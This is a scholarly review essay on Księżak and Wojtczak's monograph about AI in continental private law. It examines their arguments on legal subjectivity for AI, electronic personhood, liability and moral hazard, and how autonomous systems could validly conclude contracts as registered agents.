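# Paweł Księżak and Sylwia Wojtczak's "Toward a Conceptual Network for the Private Law of Artificial Intelligence"

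## What the book sets out to do and how it defines AI, robots and autonomy

*Toward a Conceptual Network for the Private Law of Artificial Intelligence* is a monograph by Paweł Księżak and Sylwia Wojtczak, two jurists at the University of Łódź in Poland. They ask what happens to basic concepts of civil law, such as person, will, consent, property and fault, when artificial intelligence (AI) systems make contracts, create works and cause damage. They argue that amending individual rules is not enough and that lawyers need a connected set of new or openly revised concepts. Springer published the book in January 2023 as volume 51 of "Issues in Privacy and Data Protection", a subseries of its Law, Governance and Technology Series, though none of the twelve chapters is about data protection.

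Księżak is a civil lawyer who worked for many years as a solicitor and was a judge of the Polish Supreme Court when the book came out. Wojtczak is a legal philosopher and theorist who studies values in law, legal language and how lawyers think. The opening chapter relies on her earlier work about metaphor in legal reasoning.

The Polish National Science Centre funded the work through a grant that Księżak led. In the project description, *Civil law and artificial intelligence*, the applicants said their basic goal was to find out whether civil law is ready for AI, but wrote that they were already convinced it "requires urgent, very deep changes on many levels". They planned to use philosophical, linguistic, comparative and economic methods and ruled out sociological ones. The book's case for these changes rests mostly on legal argument and invented examples, with little about how traders or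 courts actually cope with AI.

### The legal vocabulary

Private law, which continental lawyers also call civil law, governs relations between private parties in matters such as contracts, property, damage and inheritance. Those who take part in these relations are legal subjects, meaning they can hold rights, duties or powers. They include human beings as well as companies and foundations, which lawyers call juristic persons. Księżak and Wojtczak use "legal subjectivity" and "legal personhood" interchangeably, though they know that other scholars distinguish between the two.

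Legal capacity is the ability to have rights and duties. Capacity for juridical acts is the power to bring about legal effects by one's own conduct. A six-year-old in Germany can own a house but cannot sell it, because the Civil Code treats children under seven as incapable of contracting. A company has both capacities within the limits set by legislation and its own articles, though it cannot make a will because it cannot die.

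People perform a juridical act for the sake of its legal effect, and the law attaches that effect because they intended it. A contract is the standard example. Other events have legal consequences without being juridical acts. A birth or a death changes legal relations whatever anybody wants, and someone who takes in a stray dog or negligently injures a neighbour acts voluntarily but without aiming at a legal result. Księżak and Wojtczak take their definition from the Draft Common Frame of Reference of 2009 (DCFR), a set of model rules that European scholars wrote and that belongs to no single country. It defines a juridical act as "any statement or agreement", express or implied from conduct, that someone intends "to have legal effects as such".

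That definition includes intent, which creates a problem for AI. If a machine has no intent, then on the ordinary reading it cannot perform a juridical act, and a contract it concludes is either its user's juridical act or not a juridical act.

### The European debate

The book grew out of the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution of 16 February 2017 in which Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a directive on the subject. Parliament reasoned that the more autonomous robots become, the less anyone can regard them as simple tools of a manufacturer, owner or user. It was worried about contracts as well as accidents, and considered the traditional rules inapplicable where machines choose their counterparties, negotiate terms and conclude the deal.

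Parliament then asked the Commission to examine a list of options, including compulsory insurance, compensation funds and a public register. Most of the attention went to the last option on the list, a special legal status "in the long run", under which at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. Parliament noted in the same resolution that, for the time being at least, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot.

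The EU's own Economic and Social Committee and 285 signatories of an open letter in April 2018 quickly opposed the idea. Parliament reversed its position on 20 October 2020. Its resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) declared it unnecessary to give AI systems legal personality, and the preamble to its attached draft regulation describes such systems as having "neither legal personality nor human conscience". Parliament adopted the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. On the same day it also rejected legal personality for AI in a separate resolution on intellectual property.

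In another passage of the 2020 resolution, at least as relevant to the book, the European Parliament saw "no need for a complete revision of the well-functioning liability regimes" and asked for specific adjustments. Someone can deny that AI is a person and still want new legal concepts, but a whole network of them is harder to justify if the old ones work well after some adjustments. The real disagreement between Parliament in 2020 and the two jurists is over the need for such a network.

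The Commission chose to adjust the law. In April 2021 it proposed the AI Act, a regulation on the safety and marketing of AI systems. On 28 September 2022 it proposed two directives on liability, one for damage caused by fault and one for defective products. Księżak and Wojtczak, who were finishing their manuscript that autumn, thought the liability proposals only partly met Parliament's 2017 request.

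### Why new concepts

Księżak and Wojtczak begin their argument for going further with Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Kuhn observed that scientific revolutions tend to become invisible afterwards, because scientists rewrite the textbooks, keep much of the old vocabulary and present the result as one more addition to a long tradition. But the old words now relate to each other in new ways, and people on either side of the change talk past one another.

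Księżak and Wojtczak think this is even truer of lawyers, who value stability and prefer to react "step by step and bit by bit". They argue that when the world outside the law changes radically, the law must too, and that jurists should rewrite their textbooks without disguising what has happened.

The analogy with Kuhn's scientific revolutions supports the book's argument less than its prominence suggests. As Księżak and Wojtczak themselves point out, Kuhn described how scientists behave. His description does not show when keeping existing legal concepts has become too burdensome, or that private law is in a revolution. In one passage they quote, Kuhn even grants that, while the debate lasts, opponents of a new paradigm can legitimately call it little better than the old one. Księżak and Wojtczak therefore need to show later that existing concepts fail in particular institutions, such as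 contract or fault.

Księżak and Wojtczak usefully distinguish terms from concepts. A term is a name or label, while a concept is "the set of beliefs and postulates" that people hold about some characteristic of a physical or abstract object. Two lawyers may therefore use the same term and mean different things by it. For example, the Polish Civil Code reserves "legal person" for certain companies and institutions and calls human beings "natural persons", while legal theorists commonly use the wider notion of legal personhood for both. A Polish lawyer who hears that an AI system might be a legal person could be thinking of something like a company, and a philosopher of something like a human being.

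When something new turns up, legislators can deal with it in two ways. They can give it a new name and a new concept, as Polish legislators did when they added the English word "leasing" to the Civil Code alongside *najem*, the traditional rental contract. If they do this often, the concepts multiply until ordinary people can no longer follow the law. Or they can keep an old name and stretch the concept. In the Polish Criminal Code of 1969, the offence of handling stolen goods covered only tangible things, and the Code of 1997 extended it to computer software. Stretching usually works by metaphor and produces what linguists call a radial category, with a central case and outlying ones that resemble it in different respects. This can lead to equivocation, because people argue from the central case to an outlying one as if the word meant the same in both. Księżak and Wojtczak consider equivocation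 the more serious problem for debates about reform, and they give disputes over AI's legal subjectivity as a prime example.

Księżak and Wojtczak largely end up stretching existing concepts, a practice they criticise. In the conclusions they call it "both possible and necessary" to apply consciousness, knowledge, will, good faith and guilt to AI, with the necessary changes and in a special sense that depends on the system's purpose. The difference is that they say openly that they are keeping the old terms but changing their meanings. The reader has to check whether each term keeps its special sense or reverts towards the human one.

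### AI, robots and autonomy

Parliament wrote in 2017 about robots. The European Parliament asked for common definitions that would take account of five characteristics of a "smart robot":

- it acquires autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its environment, and it trades and analyses those data;
- it learns from experience and interaction, though this criterion is optional;
- it has at least a minor physical support;
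- it adapts its behaviour and actions to its environment;
- it is not alive in the biological sense.

Księżak and Wojtczak report the list but then move away from it. They had already concluded in "AI versus robot", a 2020 article in the journal *Law, Innovation and Technology*, that future legislation should deal with AI rather than robots. This makes sense for private law because a robot must have a body. Software that bargains for goods over the internet has none, yet it raises every question about intent and mistake, while a welding arm that repeats one fixed movement raises hardly any. EU legislators made the same change, using "robotics" in the title of their 2017 document and "artificial intelligence" in the titles of those from 2020 and 2021. Księżak and Wojtczak still use "AI", "robot" and sometimes "machine" interchangeably wherever they think the difference is unimportant. This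 is a bit careless, since they have just warned against using different terms for one concept.

Księżak and Wojtczak offer no definition of AI of their own. They think legislators should define it ad hoc as they draft each regulation, and they agree with the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini that AI is "a moving target". They set out the definition in the 2021 AI Act proposal, which covers software built with one or more techniques from an annexed list. The software must be able to produce outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives", such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions, that influence the environments it interacts with.

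That wording does not mention autonomy, a concept the book needs. In 2017 Parliament had defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the outside world, "independently of external control or influence". In chapter 5, Księżak and Wojtczak define autonomy by contrast with automation. They treat an algorithm that follows the scheme "if A then B" as a tool, or at most a courier for a decision that a person has already made, even when its rules are very complex, as in automated stock trading. When a computer acts automatically, they write, "no new 'will' arises" (p. 80). They attribute real decision-making, and the unpredictability that comes with it, to autonomous AI.

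Księżak and Wojtczak's recurring example is a refrigerator that does the shopping. If it orders milk whenever the milk runs out, it is carrying out its owner's decision. But it might instead study the owner's diary, health data and social circle and order a French cheese the owner has never heard of. In that case the owner decided to switch the machine on and let it shop for food, but the machine alone chose the cheese.

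Księżak and Wojtczak distinguish autonomous systems from automated ones by whether the system chooses among options that its user did not settle beforehand. Unpredictability alone is not enough. A trading program that follows fixed rules can easily surprise the person who runs it, but they still count it as automated. They also concede that the distance between the user's will and the machine's output is a matter of degree and calls for more than two extreme solutions. However, the law must at some point place a given contract in one category or the other.

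The final AI Act moved partway towards Księżak and Wojtczak's view. *Article 3* includes operation "with varying levels of autonomy" in its definition of an AI system and no longer requires humans to define the system's objectives. But little autonomy is required. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude software that only executes rules written by people, treat self-learning as optional, and count an expert system as sufficiently independent if it turns a person's input into a recommendation.

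### What the authors leave out

Księżak and Wojtczak confine themselves to weak or narrow AI, though they include systems more capable than those of 2022. They set superintelligence aside because they think nobody can predict what would follow it. If AI ever became conscious, they write in chapter 4, the legal discussion would have to start over. As a rule, they also reject the objection that "it is not possible", because they think a book about fast-moving technology must be somewhat futuristic to last more than a year.

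That refusal still holds up, but the word "narrow" is now out of date. The AI agents of 2026 run on general-purpose models and handle programming, research and correspondence. They match the book's picture of an autonomous system better than anything available when it was published, but fit poorly with its assumption that each system has one limited purpose.

The book covers private law in the continental tradition that descends from Roman law. Księżak and Wojtczak look for the core that Western legal systems share, so they work with the DCFR and similar model rules rather than one national code. They leave out constitutional, criminal and administrative law except where private law depends on it. They also leave out competition law, public procurement and the detail of EU legislation, which they regard as a changeable "overlay" on older concepts. They assume a liberal democracy and say they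 are not much interested in solutions from political systems like China's. They also assume that administrative law will provide a register for every AI system, and much of their scheme for contracts depends on this.

### How the chapters build on each other

Chapter 2 deals with legal subjectivity first because Księżak and Wojtczak hold that nothing can be said about contract, damage or property without a settled assumption about it. Chapter 3 covers will and discernment, the ability to judge what is reasonable, which human beings normally need before the law lets them bind themselves. Chapter 4 covers capacity for juridical acts, and chapter 5 covers consent. Chapter 5 discusses whose declaration it is when an AI system orders goods, and what follows if mistake, fraud or threats have distorted the declaration.

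The next three chapters cover interests and rights that an AI system might have. Chapter 6 deals with personal interests such as identity and reputation, chapter 7 with copyright, and chapter 8 with property, treating AI both as something people own and as a possible owner. Chapter 9 returns to contracts and covers their interpretation and performance. Chapter 10 is about abuse of right, the doctrine that stops people from exercising a right in an unacceptable way. One question there is whether a machine's intellectual advantage over a human counterparty could amount to such abuse.

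Chapter 11, on liability, is the longest, at more than fifty pages, and the authors describe the earlier chapters as background to it. Its questions about causation, negligence and culpability come last because they depend on the earlier ones. Before a court could ask whether an AI system was at fault, it would need to know whether such a system can owe a duty and in what sense the system decided anything.

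## Whether AI should be a legal subject: the book's argument and how scholars have answered

Chapter 2 of the book largely reworks *Endowing Artificial Intelligence with legal subjectivity*, an article Wojtczak published in *AI & Society* in 2021. She argued there that a place in social life, rather than the ability to feel or reason, decides who counts as a legal subject. The chapter keeps the article's order and much of its wording, and adds a thought experiment about zombies.

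### A status made of separate parts

The chapter's account of a legal subject draws mainly on two legal philosophers. One is Visa Kurki, whose 2019 "bundle theory" treats legal personhood as a cluster of separate but connected elements: claims against others, duties, and powers to change legal relations. A legislator can grant some of these and withhold the rest. Księżak and Wojtczak conclude that legal subjectivity comes in degrees. They make an exception for human rights, which on the prevailing view no legislator can take away.

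They illustrate this with Polish law (p. 15). Besides natural and legal persons, the Civil Code recognises organisations that have legal capacity without being legal persons. For example, a company that has its founding deed but is not yet registered can already acquire rights and be sued. Księżak and Wojtczak even include animals, because under a Polish act of 1997 animals are not things, and people owe them respect, protection and care.

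Księżak and Wojtczak take from H. L. A. Hart the idea that calling something a legal subject gives it a status rather than describing it. A judge who says "guilty" changes the defendant's legal position, and a legislator who declares something a legal subject does much the same. The passage they quote from Hart is about human action, which they replace with legal subjectivity (p. 16). Hart held that such concepts have no fixed list of necessary and sufficient conditions, physical or psychological. If that is right, nobody can find out whether an AI system is a legal subject by examining it, and someone with authority has to decide.

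Księżak and Wojtczak accept only the "general spirit" of Kurki's theory and do not say which details they reject. Rębisz (2024), in *Podmiotowość prawna sztucznej inteligencji*, a doctoral thesis on the legal subjectivity of AI, reports that Kurki would make an AI's personhood depend on whether it can function in enough legal contexts, such as owning property and making contracts. Księżak and Wojtczak seem to require only a single right or power, which is an important difference. On their definition, software with only the power to sign for parcels would be a legal subject. This makes their conclusion easier to accept, but less significant than the phrase "legal subjectivity for AI" suggests.

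### Against the ladder

Scholars who discuss the status of AI usually compare it with animals or with companies. Księżak and Wojtczak think both comparisons rely on a single scale that ranks beings by how closely they resemble humans (p. 18). On this scale, animals are lowest because they feel but do not reason. Present-day AI comes next, with imperfect reason and no feeling, followed by companies, which have the collective reason of the people in them, and then humans. A being's position determines how many rights it gets, so an AI system that acquired full reason and some feeling would rank equally with humans.

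They reply that actual legal systems do not work like this. People in comas remain legal subjects, and criminal courts hold psychopaths responsible. New Zealand has made the Whanganui River a legal person. Rębisz adds that two people represent it, one for the state and one for the tribe that lives along the river.

They also argue that the law could not apply a test of sentience. They use the philosopher David Chalmers's example of a zombie, a being that is identical to a human molecule for molecule, and that talks, pays attention and reports on its inner states, but has no conscious experience. Chalmers claimed only that such a being is logically possible. Księżak and Wojtczak ask what a legal official should do with one (p. 20). Its tissues, behaviour and brain activity are exactly like a human's, and nobody can observe whether another being has experience. So if likeness to humans decides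 who is a legal subject, the official would have to treat the zombie as one.

Księżak and Wojtczak then move from zombies to robots, which differ in having "hardware instead of wetware". They rely on the philosopher Robert Kirk, who answers four objections to the idea that a machine could really be intelligent. One objection is that computers only do what somebody programmed them to do, and Kirk replies that a program might give them human-like abilities. Another is that they are made of the wrong material, and he asks whether we would refuse to recognise intelligent extraterrestrials made of different tissue. He also sees no good argument that intelligence requires free will, and asks what a soul would contribute to understanding. Księżak and Wojtczak conclude that the law would have to recognise robots that were exactly like zombies, and that robots which merely resemble them should have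 subjectivity in proportion to the resemblance.

The argument is weaker than it looks. It works for Chalmers's perfect duplicate, because he stipulates that no evidence could distinguish it from the original. But a language model has no human body or nervous system, so an official would have many differences to consider. A test can also be useful when nobody can directly observe what it tests for; courts routinely establish intent from indirect evidence. Księżak and Wojtczak anticipate this reply by noting that psychiatrists disagree about the same defendant's sanity (p. 22), but courts still ask about sanity despite such disagreement.

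The example of coma patients shows that a legal subject need not be currently sentient, but it is compatible with a rule that protects every member of a normally sentient species. Księżak and Wojtczak accept that being human is sufficient for legal subjectivity, but find this unhelpful as a theory because it leads to endless disputes about when a human being begins.

### Presence in social life

Księżak and Wojtczak base legal subjectivity on participation in social life, "whatever the role" (p. 23), rather than on sentience and reason. This participation can be passive. For example, if a man is in a coma, his wife is still his brother's sister-in-law, and treating him as absent would change the relationships of everyone around him.

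Księżak and Wojtczak argue that a legal subject must have social value as well as presence, meaning value that affects how people relate to it and to one another. A great painting is valuable in itself, but they think it does not change the character of social relationships. Legal subjectivity follows naturally when society regards a participant as valuable in itself, and otherwise depends on the amount and quality of the participant's usefulness. They give Roman citizens as an example of the first case and Roman slaves, whom they treat as legal subjects of a narrower kind, as an example of the second (p. 24).

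Księżak and Wojtczak insist that something is first present and valued, and only then becomes a subject of law. Their best evidence is the unborn child. Under a rule inherited from Roman law, a child who is born alive can benefit from rights that arose before birth. Nobody tries to make a legal subject of an embryo miscarried in the first weeks, although it was physically no different from one that survives. They say this is because the miscarried embryo never entered social life.

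Companies, the most familiar non-human legal subjects, fit the theory less well. Księżak and Wojtczak themselves say (p. 26) that there is no trace of a company in social life until its founders conclude an agreement or draw up a deed, and that its presence is not complete until registration. Because these are legal acts, the law helps to create the company as a social participant, which is the reverse of the order they describe.

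The theory also became stricter in the book. In the article, Wojtczak wrote that presence in social life "may be the result" of having value, but in the book it is "always a result" of having value. If that is so, whatever is present already has value, and the second condition adds little.

To apply the theory to AI, Księżak and Wojtczak ask whether AI is present in social life and whether people value it there. They expected AI to become a participant soon, even if it was not one yet, because a system that speaks an understandable language can influence people's decisions and personalities. Autonomy matters less here, because the most autonomous car is still only a means of travel, while a closely supervised chatbot may lead someone to sign a contract, or to commit suicide or decide against it (p. 29). Autonomy becomes central only in later chapters.

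Księżak and Wojtczak illustrate AI's value with robots that keep older people company or help autistic children. Friends would worry about an adult who treated a teddy bear as a living companion, yet people accept attachment to a social robot as useful. The forecast about AI's presence has held up well, since many people now turn to chatbots for advice and company. It is harder to say whether this makes the chatbot a participant or a product with strong effects on participants.

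Księżak and Wojtczak want AI's legal subjectivity to be "punctual, contextual" and limited to areas where its social role justifies it (p. 31). "Punctual" means confined to particular points, so the same system could be a legal subject in one relationship and an object in another. Legislators could choose which rights and duties go with each role. They could also avoid the word "person", which Księżak and Wojtczak think would calm some opponents (p. 32).

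### Who pays when the machine is the debtor

The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions, made the most serious objection to electronic persons. Liability law not only compensates victims but also gives manufacturers a reason to be careful, and the committee warned that this incentive may disappear once liability passes from the maker to the robot. It saw "an unacceptable risk of moral hazard", the tendency to take more risks when others bear the cost, and feared that people would abuse the new status. It rejected the comparison with limited companies because, it said, a natural person is always ultimately responsible for a company.

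The 2018 open letter raised similar objections. Its signatories included AI researchers, industry leaders, politicians, and experts in law, ethics and health. In 2019 the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt put the point more sharply, warning that those who develop and use artificial agents must not be able to "outsource and escape responsibility" and pass the costs to others. She accepted that legal personhood might solve some problems but thought it would create new ones.

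Księżak and Wojtczak say that legislators can disregard the warning because they have ordinary tools for avoiding the danger (pp. 30–31). One is to give the AI system its own assets, funded by those who benefit from its actions. This helps victims, but if a system with a €1 million fund causes €5 million in damage, the victims are left €4 million short, and the people who profited lose only what they put in. The size of the fund therefore limits those people's incentive to be careful, and the chapter gives no rule for setting that size.

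Compulsory insurance is a better answer, particularly as Księżak and Wojtczak want premiums to depend on how often a system fails. A maker who pays higher premiums for an unreliable product has a reason to improve it. If the user pays, the pressure on the maker is only indirect. Insurance also does not require the machine to be a legal subject. Widło (2024) argues in *Tortious Liability for Using Artificial Intelligence* that compulsory or voluntary insurance can achieve the same effect as giving an AI system its own assets, without the doubts about the system's status.

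Księżak and Wojtczak's remaining tool is to make whoever must maintain the AI system liable for its failures. This answers the committee most directly, because a human being or a company again has something to lose. But victims would then need to sue the maintainer rather than the AI. That gives up the main practical advantage Księżak and Wojtczak claim for AI subjectivity, which is that an injured person could sue one entity, the AI, without having to work out whether the producer, user, trainer or data provider was at fault.

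Księżak and Wojtczak also say that AI makes fewer mistakes than people, so there should be less damage overall. Even if this is true, it does not answer the moral hazard objection, since liability may be part of what keeps the products safe. Their appeal to the bundle theory is more promising. Legislators could give an AI system the power to make certain contracts and leave liability for accidents with its maker. That would largely remove the moral hazard problem in accident law, but they could then no longer claim easier compensation as a benefit.

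Księżak and Wojtczak have the stronger argument on companies. Shareholders normally do not pay a company's debts, and some partnerships have only other legal persons as partners. They also imagine a legal person that has no human organs, such as a board, and consists of a smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain that carries out payments automatically. But they concede that this is so impractical as to be legally impossible at present (p. 26).

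### From a social role to a legal status

At the start of the chapter "Artificial Intelligence and Legal Subjectivity" (2023), Księżak and Wojtczak say they are "not interested in the normative aspect" and will only describe who is a legal subject and what this suggests about the future (p. 14). Seventeen pages later, they call some kind of subjectivity for AI "inescapable" and urge legal scholars to start working on proposals. In the chapter's abstract, they say outright that AI "should be endowed with legal subjectivity".

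"Inescapable" can be read as a forecast. It has had little support since then, because EU legislators passed the AI Act without making any AI system a legal person. But Księżak and Wojtczak set no date, so the forecast could still come true. If the claim is instead a recommendation, it needs reasons why the change would be good. They give some, such as easier compensation and smoother transactions, and they say legislators should grant only what is "acceptable, useful and safe". That is a normative standard, but because of the disclaimer on page 14, they don't have to defend it.

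The larger gap is between social role and legal status. A robot seal in a care home has a useful social role. The law can regulate that role without giving the seal any rights or duties. It can require the seal to be safe and its seller to be honest, and it can control what happens to the seal's recordings.

The theory itself also does not show that social facts require legal status. Whether society should give legal subjectivity to merely useful participants depends on the amount and quality of their usefulness, so society remains free to refuse. If Hart is right that people ascribe the status, social facts cannot force them to ascribe it. Banaś (2025), in *Ontology of Legal Personhood*, contrasts Legalists, who think the law can attach the status to anything, with Realists, who require an inherent attribute such as sentience or rationality. Księżak and Wojtczak reject the Realists' attributes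 but also want to limit the freedom that Legalists allow. They rely on social presence to set that limit, but the chapter never quite explains how it does so.

Księżak and Wojtczak say that a 2019 article by Roman Dremliuga and two co-authors "firmly" supports their theses, but the passage they quote is more cautious. In it, Dremliuga and his co-authors call the lack of social recognition a crucial obstacle for unusual legal persons, but say their examples do not imply that recognition is "necessary or enough for legal personhood" (p. 30).

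Other jurists have described ways to manage without making AI a legal subject, and Rębisz surveys several. Giovanni Sartor proposed in 2009 that businesses set up companies for online trading and let software agents act for them. The agents' decisions would count as the company's, and creditors could sue the company and seek payment from its capital. The Polish jurist Aleksander Chłopecki thinks personality is irrelevant and that the law needs a precise rule about when an AI system's action has legal effects and which existing person those effects belong to. Both proposals would let AI take an active part in trade.

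Pałka (2025), in *Dyskusje na temat przyznania sztucznej inteligencji podmiotowości prawnej*, examines the practical benefits claimed for AI personhood one at a time. Supporters say that personhood would close gaps in liability, allow the law to attribute a machine's declarations to a human being, and let AI acquire copyright. Pałka accepts that legislators could create partial personhood, but concludes that its aims are either not worth pursuing or achievable by simpler and proven means. This objection is harder for the book to answer than any claim about consciousness, because Księżak and Wojtczak already agree that consciousness is not the test. They need a case where the simpler means fail, and chapter 2 does not contain one. Contract law, which they turn to next, is the most likely place to find it.

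### Reception and the debate since

English-language journals do not appear to have reviewed the book. Widło cites it three times, with puzzling page references. Two are passing citations, to page 16 for a definition of AI and to page 18 for the statement that AI is more than a simple algorithm, but page 16 is about Hart and page 18 is about the ladder of legal subjects. The third is to page 19 for the proposal to create an electronic person, although Księżak and Wojtczak discuss electronic persons on page 32. There, Widło presents them as advocates of AI personality and disagrees, arguing that it is too early to create electronic persons while nobody is sure what conditions they should meet.

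Rębisz's position is closer to the book's. The thesis recommends "punctual" legal subjectivity for some advanced systems. Its survey of Polish views discusses Wojtczak's article and an earlier chapter by Księżak, but its bibliography omits the book, so it shows the influence of their ideas more than of the book itself. Rębisz also makes a high degree of autonomy a key condition, which the book does not, and models the electronic person on a company, with a statute and participants who benefit from its business.

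Before the book appeared, Mocanu (2022) had already used the bundle theory in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems* to examine partial legal capacity, an idea from German civil law, as a status for AI. Księżak and Wojtczak cite that article as accepting a concept similar to theirs (p. 31).

Among more recent work, Folková (2025), in *Negotiating Personhood Beyond the Human*, offers the deepest support for the idea that relationships matter more than inner properties. Drawing on the philosopher Bruno Latour and anthropological studies of animist societies, Folková suggests asking when, and in which situation, something is a person, whereas lawyers usually ask what sort of thing it is. This approach is very close to treating a system as a subject in one relationship and an object in another, but Folková presents it as a philosophical thought experiment, not as rules a court could apply.

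The argument that consciousness matters also persists. A Polish article on whether AI could have personal rights of its own, *Dobra osobiste sztucznej inteligencji a doktrynalna konstrukcja ochrony dóbr osobistych* (2023), starts from the values that justify such rights and ties the rights to self-awareness at least comparable to a human's. This requirement is easier to defend for rights that protect dignity or feelings than for the power to buy groceries. The bundle theory allows for that distinction, so someone could accept both the article's view of personal rights and a limited contractual role for AI.

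The computer scientist Joanna Bryson is the most forceful recent opponent of making AI a legal subject. The book twice quotes a 2017 article she wrote with two co-authors, on the point that legal personality is divisible. In *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, Bryson (2026) argues that nobody can build an artefact that is a human being's peer, and that if something people can manufacture and quickly copy had responsibility, it would become "just a vector of power for capital". Copying makes the moral hazard problem worse, since an owner could spread one risky business over a thousand systems, each with its own small fund. Limited subjectivity is at best a partial answer, because even a narrow power becomes considerable when one owner holds it through a thousand systems.

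*Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, criticizes supporters for presenting personhood as the next step in a long expansion of rights, sometimes with the emancipation of slaves as a precedent. Księżak and Wojtczak mostly avoid this argument. They mention slaves as a much less flattering precedent, to show that a society can give legal standing to those it values only for their use.

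Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI by statute. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also denies personhood to animals and natural features, and in 2024 Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood. It is unclear how far such laws would block the book's proposal. If personhood is a bundle, a court would have to decide how many rights or powers an AI system can hold before it counts as a person, and Księżak and Wojtczak are willing to do without the word "person".

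## How an AI system could make a valid contract

Under the DCFR, two parties make a contract when they intend to enter into a binding legal relationship and reach sufficient agreement. This test is hard to apply to the refrigerator that chose a French cheese by itself. Neither the owner nor the machine consciously intended to buy the cheese, but the shop has delivered it and expects payment. Księżak and Wojtczak try to explain whose contract this is without pretending that the owner chose the cheese or that the machine has a mind.

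### Tool, person, slave or agent

The simplest answer is that AI is a tool, like a pen or a telephone, and that its declarations are its user's. Księżak and Wojtczak accept this for automated systems but not for autonomous ones. A vending machine's sales are valid even if the businessman who installed it has a stroke on the way back to the office, because the machine only carries out his earlier decision (p. 68). But they call it "absolutely counterfactual" to say that a sleeping owner intended a purchase his refrigerator made (p. 81), and they point out that nobody can supervise a high-frequency trading system while it is trading (p. 62).

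This objection is weaker than it sounds. Contract law regularly holds people to standard terms they have never read, and Księżak and Wojtczak describe the attribution of an AI's declarations to someone else as "entirely normative" (p. 80). Legislators could therefore make owners pay for whatever their refrigerators buy without claiming that the owners wanted it. The tool model has more trouble when a legal outcome depends on what somebody knew. Suppose an AI system buys a painting that its data identify as stolen. The owner honestly doesn't know this, and a tool cannot know anything, so on this model nobody has acted in bad faith.

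Full legal personality would avoid the difficulty, since the system could then represent people as a human or a company does. Księżak and Wojtczak think this goes further than necessary and might be dangerous (p. 82).

Other scholars have looked to Roman slavery for a model. A Roman slave could own nothing, but the head of the household could set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for the slave to trade with. Creditors could then sue the head of the household only up to the value of the fund. Księżak and Wojtczak reply that a slave was a conscious human being whom the law had deprived of freedom and could set free again, while all of an AI's abilities are artificial. They accept the comparison only as a metaphor (pp. 81–82). That is a good reason not to liken machines to slaves, but it isn't an objection to using such a fund, which would limit the owner's debts in the same way whoever did the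 trading.

Księżak and Wojtczak's own answer is that an AI system could act as an agent. In law, an agent makes contracts in the name of someone else, the principal, who becomes the party to them. Agents have always been persons, but Księżak and Wojtczak think this is only because nothing else could do the job (p. 83). An agent takes on no rights or debts under the contract, so it needs only the capacity to act as an agent. That capacity is the limited legal subjectivity they argued for in chapter 2.

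Księżak and Wojtczak separate an agent's authorisation from the relationship behind it, as Polish law does. This is their answer to lawyers who may object that principal and agent need an agreement with each other, which a refrigerator cannot make. The relationship behind the authorisation may be employment, kinship or mere politeness when the agent is human, and could be the copyright in the system or a licence to use it when the agent is an AI (pp. 82–83). They think existing law allows this reading, and that small amendments would be enough if it does not.

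### A substitute for free will

An agent has to decide something, so Księżak and Wojtczak next ask whether AI has anything like free will. On their modest account, a free being must have real alternatives and be able to respond to the same circumstances in different ways. When it exercises that freedom, it must make its own decision and have a reason for it (pp. 38–39). They believe advanced neural networks meet all these conditions and lack only consciousness.

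They then argue that the law needs consciousness mainly as a source of information. People must be conscious to know whether they acted freely and to tell others. Without consciousness, they would be "black boxes" (p. 58). An AI system could instead record how it reached a decision, and a judge could inspect the record to see whether anyone had interfered. Companies already keep similar records in the minutes of their board meetings.

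This argument is reasonable for contracts. The law requires a conscious decision partly to protect people who cannot look after their own interests. A refrigerator has no interests, and its owner can protect their own by choosing whether to authorise it.

Księżak and Wojtczak call their substitute for free will "unhindered competence of deciding" (UCD). An AI system has it only if all ten of these conditions hold (p. 48):

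1. Its provider has registered or certified its main characteristics, including its purpose and its method of reasoning.
2. People can fully explain the system and what it does.
3. It learns without supervision, or its supervised training is over.
4. No person and no other AI can influence how it collects data or how it chooses.
5. It collects the data for the best possible choice unsupervised, from the best sources available in the circumstances, and has the hardware to do so.
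6. It has adequate ways of checking and evaluating those data.
7. It finds at least two options.
8. It picks one of them because of its registered purpose.
9. It acts on that choice.
10. Its purpose, data and registered method of reasoning justify what it chose and did.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. Just before listing the conditions, Księżak and Wojtczak review the research on explaining AI and find it discouraging. A trace of a program's operations does not by itself give people an explanation they can understand, and an explanation of how the program reached a decision does not show that the decision was right (pp. 44–45). Explanations can also expose trade secrets, and programmers and consumers need different ones. In chapter 4, they "doubt that it is possible" to make AI fully explainable (p. 58).

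On the book's own terms, few systems might qualify. The easiest systems to explain are small decision trees and rule-based programs. But the book treats programs that follow fixed rules as mere tools, which need no UCD. The systems that would need UCD are mostly large neural networks, which are the hardest to explain.

Księżak and Wojtczak make their conclusion conditional on AI reaching "the proper degree of explainability", which is less than the full explainability in the list. A lower standard could work, since a court deciding a dispute about cheese might need only a reliable log of the data, the options, the instructions and any outside interference. But they never say what degree is proper, even though the validity of every contract would depend on it.

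The fourth condition, that nobody may influence how the system chooses, conflicts with another part of the book. Under this condition, a provider who can change the system's software remotely might deprive it of UCD. Yet Księżak and Wojtczak rely on "human oversight" to keep the system from harming owners who lose consciousness (p. 71). They would need to distinguish permissible supervision from interference, and the list doesn't do this.

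### What registration would do

Nobody could test all ten conditions every time a machine bought milk, so Księżak and Wojtczak want a public register of every AI system, preferably one for the whole European Union (pp. 65–66). It would sort systems into classes, from those with no power to make contracts to those with broad powers. Each system would identify itself with a symbol, so that anyone dealing with it could look up its purpose, its risks and the person liable for it.

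A system's capacity would begin at registration and cover only its registered purpose. This is stricter than company law. A company registered to trade in exotic wood can usually make a valid contract for something else, though its directors may have to answer to its members. Any contract an AI system made outside its registered purpose would be void, meaning it never had legal effect (p. 63).

Registration would also create a rebuttable presumption that the system has the capacity stated in its entry. Someone could rebut it by proving that the system lacked UCD when it made the contract because of a serious defect, wrong data or hacking, and the contract would then be void (p. 66).

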